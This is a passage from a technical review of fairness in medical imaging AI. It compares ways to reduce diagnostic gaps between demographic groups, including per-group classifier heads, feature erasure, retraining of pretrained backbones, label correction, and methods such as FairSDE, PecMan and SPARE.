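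If the features have exactly the same distribution in every group, any shared head and threshold will flag the same share of each group, even if one group has more disease. The error rates of any two groups then add up to at least the difference in prevalence, however good the images are. For example, if 60% of women and 40% of men are sick and the system flags a share r of each, its error rate is at least |0.6 − r| for women and |r − 0.4| for men, and these add up to at least 0.2.

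A weaker requirement is that the features have the same distribution among sick patients of every group, and likewise among healthy ones. This avoids the forced errors and gives equal error rates, but a shared head's probabilities can't be correct for every group when disease rates differ. Features that are equally common in sick and healthy patients imply a 50% risk in a group where half the patients are sick and a 20% risk in a group where a fifth are, but a shared head has to give the same probability in both. Per-group heads could correct this with a different intercept for each group.

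Both requirements also ignore differences among patients with the same label. If the sick patients in group A mostly have severe disease and those in group B mostly mild disease, the backbone can match the two distributions only by giving some mild cases in B the same features as severe cases in A. The backbone then represents similar patients differently, which is harder to notice than different treatment in the head. Petersen and colleagues add that features matched on one dataset may not match at another hospital.

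They also see a possible benefit in encoding. For patients who fit no standard category, a network that learns the relevant aspects of sex or ethnicity itself might work better than one that depends on recorded categories. They admit this view is idealised, and none of the frozen-backbone studies test it.

The erasure results support the first half of their claim. On CheXpert, the sex gap was close to zero before and after erasure, although a neural network could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's features with an AUC of 0.994. So group-blind features were not necessary for women and men to be underdiagnosed at similar rates. The second half is harder to test because LEACE only equalises the groups' average features. After erasure, the race gap on RAD-DINO stayed at 0.096. A linear probe could then barely detect race (AUC 0.541), but a neural network still could to some extent (AUC 0.666).

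In the age results, however, removing part of the age information clearly reduced a gap. Petersen and colleagues object to strict matching but accept that milder methods may help if a developer tunes them to limit the harm. For a group on which a model performs badly, they would start with balanced training, more data from that group and a check for biased labels.

### Whether a new head can overwrite bias from pretraining

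A frozen backbone may also carry a bias that the head's training data don't contain. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted such a bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet before training a network. They then froze the network and fitted a new last layer to other photographs without the square. Adding the square to test photographs still caused mistakes.

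The researchers next tried to remove the bias by adding the square to training photographs of every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. This didn't fully work with a frozen backbone, but it did when they let all the layers change.

Their explanation starts with the update rule for logistic regression. Each training example x with label y changes the weights in proportion to

(σ(w·x) − y) · x

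so the weights can only move along combinations of the training examples. A head with 768 weights and 300 training patients has at least 468 directions in which it never learns anything. If a developer continues training from an old head, that head's weights in those directions stay as they were. Starting from zero, or penalising large weights, avoids this particular problem, but not a bias in how the backbone computes the features.

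Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. One task was to detect bags under the eyes in photographs of celebrities. Women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in both the training and the test photographs, and the false-positive rate was 0.46 lower for women than for men. Raising that share to 30% in the training photographs reduced the difference to 0.27 with no loss of AUC. At 40%, the difference was 0.05 and the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.85.

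That version of the experiment needed new photographs. Giving more weight to existing photographs also helped, but less. With weighting equivalent to 40%, the difference was 0.17 and the AUC was 0.86.

Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, and they think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they had frozen most of their network's layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square experiment, but not another of the 2022 experiments. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones using mostly old men and young women, then retrained it on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of each combination of age and gender. The network remained more likely to call men old, whether or not the backbone was frozen during retraining.

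The remaining disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. In the face experiment, the network had learned to use gender for the same task it performed later, whereas Wang and Russakovsky mostly used backbones trained for something else. Wang and Russakovsky also counted a large reduction in bias as success, while Salman and colleagues looked for any bias that remained. The amount of new data matters too. When the task was to detect eye bags, a backbone trained to recognise gender stopped being more biased than others only when it had about 4,096 training photographs.

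None of these experiments used medical images, and a bias tied to a yellow square is much cruder than any likely in a chest X-ray backbone. But the result from Salman and colleagues is the more relevant one for a developer who keeps the backbone frozen, because balancing the head's training data may leave some of the bias in place. Refitting the head alone can still sometimes work. Wang and Russakovsky cite earlier research in which a new last layer helped to overcome a spurious association, although the researchers had 130,216 photographs to train on.

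### Unfreezing the backbone

Retraining the backbone can recover disease information that the frozen features lack, and sometimes also narrows the gaps between subgroups. In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) compared frozen and retrained versions of two backbones on CheXpert.

| Backbone | Version | AUC | Sex gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
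| MoCo-v3 | Frozen | 0.719 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| MoCo-v3 | Retrained | 0.787 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| MAE | Frozen | 0.667 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| MAE | Retrained | 0.793 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

Both backbones were pretrained on everyday photographs, so retraining could improve them more than it would a chest X-ray backbone. In *FairMedFM*, retraining with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to the backbone's layers, raised the average AUC by 0.077 for women and 0.053 for men. The difference between the sexes grew from 0.005 to 0.020.

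A middle course is to retrain only the weights most closely tied to the bias. Xue, Yan and colleagues (2024) did this for melanoma detection in *BMFT*. They estimated how much each weight in a trained network influenced the difference between groups and how much it influenced the diagnosis, then picked the half with the most influence on the difference relative to the diagnosis. They retrained those weights to reduce the difference, then fitted a new last layer, all on a separate set of images with equal numbers from each group.

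On one outside test set, Xue and colleagues' method reached an AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.589 for a method that retrained only the last layer. The difference in error rates between women and men was only about 0.004 for both methods. On another test set, the last-layer method had an even smaller difference, 0.0007, but its AUC was 0.482, and a classifier no better than guessing can easily be wrong equally often for everyone. Xue and colleagues' method reached only 0.512 on that test set, so it isn't a dependable remedy either.

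Unfreezing the backbone can also create a new reliance on group information. In Sharma's experiment on PAPILA, it nearly doubled the correlation between glaucoma scores and age in healthy eyes.

### Choosing a backbone with different pretraining

Khan and colleagues retrained six backbones on CheXpert. Those pretrained on medical images had higher AUCs but wider gaps than those pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers then balanced the retraining data by cutting every racial group to the size of the smallest. This helped, but the backbones pretrained on everyday photographs were still fairer in most comparisons, so they concluded that balancing can't fully remove bias from pretraining.

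The experiment suggests that pretraining affects the gap, but it can't show that all of the remaining gap comes from pretraining, since biased labels or harder images could contribute with any backbone. Many of the differences are also small. Pretraining on two chest X-ray collections instead of only the smaller one reduced the sex gap from 0.0158 to 0.0129 and the race gap from 0.0309 to 0.0282. When Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the pretraining from another random starting point, the race gap changed by a median of 0.012. Khan and colleagues average over 14 findings, which reduces such noise, but they don't estimate how much remains.

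Later comparisons don't support a general preference for pretraining on everyday photographs. Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, in *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, tested classifiers for "no finding" on 243,331 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. The gap in false-positive rates between Black and White patients was 0.085 with RAD-DINO, 0.066 with Google's chest X-ray backbone and 0.071 with an ordinary network trained on the labels. The 95% interval for the ordinary network, 0.055 to 0.088, includes the other two figures. The medical backbones' gaps were similar to, and sometimes smaller than, those of DINOv2, the general image model.

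*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) trained classifiers on women, on men or on everyone. DINOv2 looked fairer, with no significant gaps between the sexes, but it also had the lowest median score. For most backbones, training on everyone worked better than training on one sex, which is another reason not to assume that separate heads will help.

The group with the lower AUC also tends to stay the same when the backbone changes. *FairMedFM* compared 11 backbones for classification, and the same sex usually did worse on a given dataset regardless of backbone. This suggests that the gap comes from the images, the patients or the labels, so a new backbone is unlikely to correct it.

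Improving the labels may be an easier correction. Khosravi and colleagues replaced labels from a rule-based program with labels that a language model extracted from the radiologists' reports. The race gap fell by 18% to 24%, depending on the classifier, and the age gap by 35% to 46%. If they also changed the test labels, part of the drop may come from measuring the gap more accurately rather than from better classifiers. Either explanation is a good reason to check the labels before replacing the backbone.

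Developers who can do their own pretraining have two further options. The first is to pretrain on radiographs paired with reports, which in *FRAME* improved the worst-off racial group's AUC much more than it narrowed the gap between groups. The second is to add adversarial debiasing to this kind of pretraining, as *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) does. Debiasing the image and text features together gave better diagnosis and smaller gaps than debiasing the image features alone, probably because pairing images with reports can itself introduce group information.

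### From test result to correction

The table starts with the results that require the smallest changes. If several rows apply, the developer should make the change in the first of those rows and measure again before trying the next.

| Test result | Least change likely to help |
|---|---|
| The gap is no larger than chance would produce | None yet; test more sick patients from the small groups |
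| A second reading finds more missed diagnoses in one group's labels | Correct the labels, then refit the head and reset the threshold |
| Groups have similar AUCs but different error rates | A threshold or constant for each group |
| A refitted shared head beats the original one for every group | Keep the refitted head |
| A nonlinear shared head beats the linear one for the worst-off group | Keep the nonlinear head, with short training to limit privacy risks |
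| A group's own head beats the shared head, including at equal sample sizes | Per-group heads, if the group has enough patients |
| Scores follow age or sex among patients with the same diagnosis, and matched tests point to a shortcut | Refit on balanced data; if that fails, erase the attribute within each diagnosis |
| No head helps, but features from the suspicious area or another layer do | Pass different features to the head |
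| No head helps on this backbone, but one does on another | Change the backbone |
| Only retraining the network on images raises the group's AUC | Unfreeze part of the backbone, then repeat the tests for reliance |
| The group's AUC stays low even after retraining the whole network | Better images or additional clinical data for that group |

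## Deciding which head a patient gets

A developer who adopts per-group heads needs a rule for choosing which head scores each new patient. The simplest rule is to use the head for the group listed in the patient's record. A developer who can't or won't use the record can train another model to choose or blend heads based on the image. The most cautious option is to use the shared head by default and a group's own head only if it has done better in testing.

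### The theory of decoupled classifiers

Dwork and colleagues (2018) call classifiers "decoupled" when each group has a separate one. Their procedure trains several candidates for each group, then picks the combination with the lowest joint loss, which can include differences between groups as well as errors.

The basic argument for decoupling takes one line. If R_a(h) is the average loss of head h on group a, and p_a is that group's share of patients, then

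min_h Σ_a p_a·R_a(h) ≥ Σ_a p_a·min_h R_a(h)

The total on the right can't be higher than the total on the left, because the right side uses each group's best head while the left side uses one head for every group. But this assumes that the developer has enough patients to find each group's best head.

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) proposed a requirement that can expose a shortage of data. As Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, each group should do at least as well with its own classifier as with the shared one or with any other group's:

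R_a(h_a) ≤ R_a(h_shared) and R_a(h_a) ≤ R_a(h_b) for every other group b

A group that fails the first condition would be better off without a separate head. One that fails the second would get better diagnoses by claiming to belong to another group. Neither condition requires the groups to do equally well.

The FairDi heads of Masroor and colleagues nearly pass this test on HAM10000, but men do slightly better with the distilled shared head than with their own. Although the difference could easily be due to chance, it gives men no reason to prefer their own head.

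In *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) report a clearer failure. They trained networks on parts of Fitzpatrick17k, the collection of skin photographs, and tested them on light and dark skin. For patients with dark skin, a network trained only on dark skin was less accurate than one trained only on light skin, probably because the dataset has many more images of light skin.

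### Going by the recorded group

Choosing the head from the patient's recorded group gives the correct head whenever the record is correct, and it needs no extra model. Supporters also argue that group membership is useful medical information. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* that skin type affects sensitivity to ultraviolet light, and that men are twice as likely as women to develop basal cell carcinoma. Tan and colleagues add that doctors routinely take age, sex and ethnicity into account.

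These examples don't all call for separate weights, since a disease that is merely more common in one group needs only a different constant.

Some evidence suggests that separate models can help. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) compares models each trained on a single skin tone group with a model trained on balanced data. Over 20 runs, the separate models had smaller gaps in AUC, balanced accuracy and calibration, and performed somewhat better. In *Exploring Positive-Sum Fairness in Medical AI*, using race as an input raised overall performance but widened the gaps between groups.

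Race labels are often missing, as in most of *FRAME*'s chest X-ray collections, or too coarse for choosing a head. On MIMIC-CXR, Tan et al. and Zhang et al. both reduce race to White and non-White, which gives Black, Asian and Hispanic patients the same head. Tan et al. also leave out patients whose race is recorded as "other". A hospital can't leave patients out, so it has to keep a shared head for those without a usable label.

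Separate heads can also encode a difference in medical care as if it were biological. In the MIMIC-CXR data of Zhang and colleagues, 65% of White patients' radiographs and 52% of non-White patients' have a finding. If findings looked the same in both groups, the two heads would differ only in their constants, and a radiograph that gets a probability of 0.55 from the head for White patients would get 0.41 from the other. With a cutoff of 0.5, the system would flag a White patient and clear a non-White patient with the same radiograph. Both probabilities could be correct for this hospital, but the difference in rates may come from who gets an X-ray and why, in which case it could change with hospital policy.

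Kidney specialists have already debated whether a formula should depend on a patient's race. A widely used formula from 2009 raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by about 16%, which could delay their referral for a transplant. In 2021, a task force of American kidney organisations recommended a formula that does not use race.

The legal position on per-group heads is less clear. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante, 2022) warns that deliberately worsening predictions for one group to close a gap raises ethical and legal problems, because it gives groups different standards of care. It also questions whether demographic groups are well defined. Per-group heads need not make anyone worse off, but they explicitly apply a different classifier to each group, so a hospital that uses them will probably face the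 same questions.

In the United States, a 2024 federal rule required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Choosing a head by the race, sex or age in a patient's record uses such an input. A distilled shared head uses the group only in training, so the rule may apply to it differently.

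### Choosing the head from the image

If the patient's group is unknown, the best prediction is an average of the heads' predictions, weighted by the probability that the patient belongs to each group. By Jones and Glocker's argument, a sufficiently flexible shared head on the same features can learn this average. In principle, then, a model for choosing heads can outperform only a simpler shared head, such as a linear one.

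Blending also avoids an arbitrary boundary. If one group is patients up to 55 and the other is patients over 55, the recorded-group rule sends patients aged 55 and 56 to different heads, although their skin is hardly different. Xu and colleagues designed FairMoE partly for such patients. It replaces each convolutional layer with one copy per group, and a small router in each layer uses the image to pick a copy. If the router gives one group a high score, it nearly always picks that group's copy. For patients near the boundary, the choice is closer to random and can differ from layer to layer, so each copy also learns from some patients of the other group.

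On Fitzpatrick17k, FairMoE raised the F1 score from 0.449 to 0.486 for light skin and from 0.490 to 0.522 for dark skin. A network with a shared backbone and separate last layers reached 0.459 and 0.492. However, FairMoE has extra copies of every convolutional layer, so part of its gain may come from its larger size. The difference in recall (sensitivity) between light and dark skin also grew, from 0.043 to 0.057.

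### PecMan's gate

Zhang and colleagues' PecMan system divides cases between group heads and clinicians. It builds on FairDi's frozen backbone and per-group heads, and adds a gate, a second ResNet18 trained on the images. For each image, the gate assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each group's head and to a clinician. A consolidator model then combines the weighted predictions into one diagnosis. In use, PecMan rounds each weight to 0 or 1 and can use several predictions for the same image.

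The men's head and the clinician both classified one woman's benign lesion as malignant, while the women's head classified it as benign. The gate assigned weights of 0.21 to the men's head, 0.85 to the women's head and 0.61 to the clinician. The men's head was therefore excluded, and the consolidator correctly returned "benign".

The developer sets the coverage, the share of cases that the AI handles without a clinician. At 50% coverage on HAM10000, 34.74% of all cases went to the head that matched the patient's sex and 14.56% to the other head, so the gate picked the matching head about 70% of the time when it used one. Always picking the men's head would match the patient's sex for 54% of the images in the dataset.

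These mistakes probably did little harm on HAM10000, because each sex's head also did adequately on the other sex. FairDi's results with swapped heads suggest that sending 30% of patients to the wrong head might lower AUC by roughly 0.005 on HAM10000 and about 0.02 on PAPILA. A developer should therefore measure how much AUC drops when the heads are swapped before worrying about the gate's accuracy.

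Zhang and colleagues summarise performance by averaging AUC over all levels of coverage. PecMan scored 0.976 on HAM10000 and 0.930 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.946 and 0.912 for LECODU, an earlier method that also combines models with clinicians.

The clinicians were simulated, which probably makes PecMan look better than it would with real doctors. On HAM10000, the simulation took the correct diagnosis and changed it at random in 2% of cases. If a model is wrong in 8% of cases and the clinician's errors are unrelated to the model's, both are wrong in only 0.16%. Real doctors and models are likely to misdiagnose some of the same lesions. If half of the clinician's errors fell on cases the model also got wrong, both would be wrong in 1%, and the system would have far fewer chances to use one to correct the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may depend on the difficulty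 of the case and the patient's group.

It is also uncertain how much the per-group heads contribute. Performance fell in an ablation that replaced them with FairDi's single distilled head, but that version could only select either the model or the clinician, whereas PecMan can combine them. A fairer test would keep the gate and the consolidator but use several shared heads, each trained from a different random start.

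### Using a separate head only where it helps

Tan and colleagues call their method FairSDE, for "fair selective demographic experts". An expert is a linear head for one group, together with features trained to keep the groups apart. This is the opposite of adversarial debiasing, since it trains the backbone to produce features that reveal the group. The training also learns a central point for each combination of group and diagnosis, and moves each patient's features towards the matching point and away from the others.

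The developer then compares each expert with an ordinary shared model on validation patients. One version of the selection takes whichever does better for each group. The other solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise Δ − λ·Σ_a p_a·α_a, subject to α_a ≥ α_shared,a for every group

Here α_a is the performance for group a with the chosen model, Δ is the largest difference between groups, and λ sets the importance of overall performance. The constraint is the paper's definition of "no harm". A solution always exists, because the developer can use the shared model for everyone.

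The medical tests used HAM10000, 51,450 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, and Harvard-GF, a glaucoma dataset of 3,300 patients split equally among Asian, Black and White people. The table gives the worst-group AUC, averaged over three runs. The plain heads are linear heads, one per group, on the ordinary model's features, so they are the closest match to per-group heads on a frozen backbone.

| Dataset and grouping | Shared model | Plain per-group heads | FairSDE |
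|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, sex | 0.8278 | 0.8220 | 0.8348 |
| HAM10000, age | 0.7513 | 0.7373 | 0.7603 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.8153 | 0.8162 | 0.8192 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.8170 | 0.8189 | 0.8217 |
| Harvard-GF, sex | 0.8054 | 0.8421 | 0.8120 |
| Harvard-GF, race | 0.7813 | 0.8044 | 0.7861 |

FairSDE improved on the shared model every time, but by less than 0.01. On Harvard-GF, its gains were smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Plain heads did worse than the shared model on HAM10000, made almost no difference on MIMIC-CXR, and easily beat FairSDE on Harvard-GF.

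Tan and colleagues attribute the Harvard-GF result to its balanced groups, but perhaps any new head would have helped. Separate heads raised the overall AUC by 0.028 when patients were grouped by sex and by 0.022 when they were grouped by race. A poor original head would explain both gains, whereas it would be a coincidence if two unrelated ways of dividing the patients were almost equally useful. Testing a refitted shared head would settle the question.

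The "no harm" guarantee holds only on the validation patients. In the first run on Harvard-GF with patients grouped by sex, selection gave the better-off sex its expert, which had a test AUC of 0.8366, compared with 0.8380 for the shared model. In the second run, selection kept the shared model for the other sex, although the expert would have done better. Harvard-GF has 300 validation patients. If half of each sex have glaucoma, an AUC measured on 150 patients has a standard error of about 0.035. Comparing two models on the same patients cancels part of this error, but differences of 0.01 remain hard to detect.

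The version that minimises the gap has a more serious flaw, because it can narrow the gap by giving one group a worse model. In the third run, the experts would have given the two sexes AUCs of 0.8217 and 0.8313. The optimisation kept the expert for the first but returned to the shared model for the second, which lowered that AUC to 0.8202. The gap shrank from 0.0095 to 0.0015 without improving diagnosis for either sex. This counts as "no harm" because the method compares each result with the shared model rather than with the best model available. Using the better model for each group is easier for a hospital to defend.

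The selection step works with any frozen backbone, even though the rest of FairSDE requires training one. Choosing the head with the higher validation AUC exaggerates the benefit. If two heads are equally good and the difference between their validation AUCs has a standard error of 0.02, the chosen head will appear to beat the shared head by 0.008 on average. It is safer to switch a group to its own head only if a bootstrap interval for the improvement lies above zero.

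### How much of the network to separate

SPARE, the method in *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, trains a network for each group but also uses data from the other groups' patients. Xu and colleagues varied how many layers of a ResNet18 the groups shared. The table gives F1 scores on Fitzpatrick17k and on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions.

| Layers with separate weights | Light skin | Dark skin | Younger | Older |
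|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.449 | 0.490 | 0.743 | 0.758 |
| Last layer only | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.756 | 0.774 |
| About half | 0.479 | 0.517 | 0.771 | 0.785 |
| All | 0.488 | 0.517 | 0.780 | 0.796 |

Performance rose as more of the network became group-specific. Separating only the last layer, which is all that per-group heads do, gave 15% to 62% of the full gain.

This doesn't show that separate weights caused the improvement, because the fully separate networks also use SPARE's weighting of patients, and the fully shared network doesn't. In the same paper, separate networks trained only on their own group's patients scored 0.453 for light skin and 0.492 for dark skin, barely better than the fully shared network. Most of the gain therefore depends on how SPARE uses the other group's images.

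When training the network for group A, SPARE gives every image a weight of e^(−d), where

d = α·d_c + (1 − α)·d_g

Here d_c is the image's distance from the boundary between diagnoses, and d_g is its distance from the region that a second classifier assigns to group A, or zero if the image is in that region. Images therefore get more weight when their diagnosis is uncertain or when they resemble group A's images. With α = 0.5 and d_c = 0.4, an image with d_g = 0 has a weight of 0.82, and one with d_g = 0.8 has a weight of 0.55.

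SPARE finds these distances in a whole network by searching for the smallest change to the image that flips the prediction. With linear heads on frozen features, the distance is |w·z + b|/|w|, so a developer could try the same weighting for per-group heads with very little computation, though it has been tested only on whole networks.

### The cost of splitting the data

HAM10000 has 530 images of malignant lesions from women, about 424 of them for training. A linear head on ResNet18's 512 features has 513 parameters, including the bias.

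The bell-curve example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose disease moves the average patient by d = 2 in the same direction for both sexes, and the head scores patients along the difference between the average sick and average healthy patient in the training data. With p features, m sick patients and n healthy ones, random errors in those averages reduce the head's signal-to-noise ratio to about

d² / √(d² + p·(1/m + 1/n))

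For a head trained only on women's images, 424 malignant and 3,214 benign, this gives an AUC of 0.889. A shared head trained on both sexes reaches 0.908, and the ceiling is 0.921. Splitting the data therefore lowers the AUC for women by about 0.02, which is as large as many of the gains papers report for separate heads.

In this example, a separate head for women outperforms the shared head only when the disease directions for women and men are more than about 36 degrees apart. The earlier rough estimate for FairDi's two HAM10000 heads was 24 degrees. Splitting probably does less harm in practice, because real features are correlated and developers usually penalise large weights. Still, a small group's disease features must differ substantially from those of other patients before the group benefits from its own head.

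### Intersecting groups

Testing one attribute at a time can hide a gap completely. Suppose sensitivity is 0.8 for younger women and older men, and 0.6 for older women and younger men, with equal numbers in each group. Sensitivity is then 0.7 for women, men, younger patients and older patients.

Fitting a head to every combination of patient attributes quickly becomes impractical. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin types make 48 groups. If HAM10000's 1,438 malignant images were spread evenly across them, each group would have about 30. Zhang and colleagues also warn that every additional group model needs its own validation and monitoring.

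One compromise is to add a small correction to the shared weights for each sex, age band and skin type. That takes 12 corrections instead of 48 heads, and each correction is fitted on many more patients than a head would be. They can't fully account for a pattern like the one above, where the effect of age is reversed between the sexes. Developers should therefore test on finer groups than the heads use, as far as the number of sick patients allows.

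### When the groups with the gap are the wrong groups to use

A performance gap between women and men doesn't necessarily mean that sex is the right basis for separate heads. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts with a real case of a chest X-ray model that did better for one sex, even after its training data was balanced by sex. The model was using chest drains and heart monitor wires as signs of disease, and these were more common in one sex. Once researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

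Alloula and colleagues built a similar problem into CheXpert, with effusion as the disease and a pacemaker as the misleading object. The presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other, but was unrelated to the diagnosis in the test data. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 0.90 on validation images with the misleading pattern and 0.66 on the test images.

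Separate heads for patients with and without a pacemaker raised the test AUC by 0.07. Grouping by sex couldn't address the problem, because the pacemaker matches the diagnosis in at least 80% of the training images however the sexes are weighted. Across four datasets and four methods, using the groups that showed the gap made overall performance worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments.

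It didn't make the results fairer either. With no correction, accuracy for the worse-off of the groups that showed the gap averaged 0.705. With two methods that reweight the training data, it averaged 0.694 when the reweighting was based on those groups and 0.779 when the developer balanced combinations of the misleading attribute and the label.

The experiments cover only misleading associations that disappear in the test data, not diseases that look different in different groups, where separate heads could help most. But a developer can't tell from the gap alone which situation caused it, and separate heads for each sex would both learn the pacemaker shortcut. Before fitting separate heads, the developer should check whether the gap remains among patients with the same devices, X-ray view and scanner. If it disappears, the developer should group the training data by the device, view or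 scanner responsible, and still report the results by sex, age and race.
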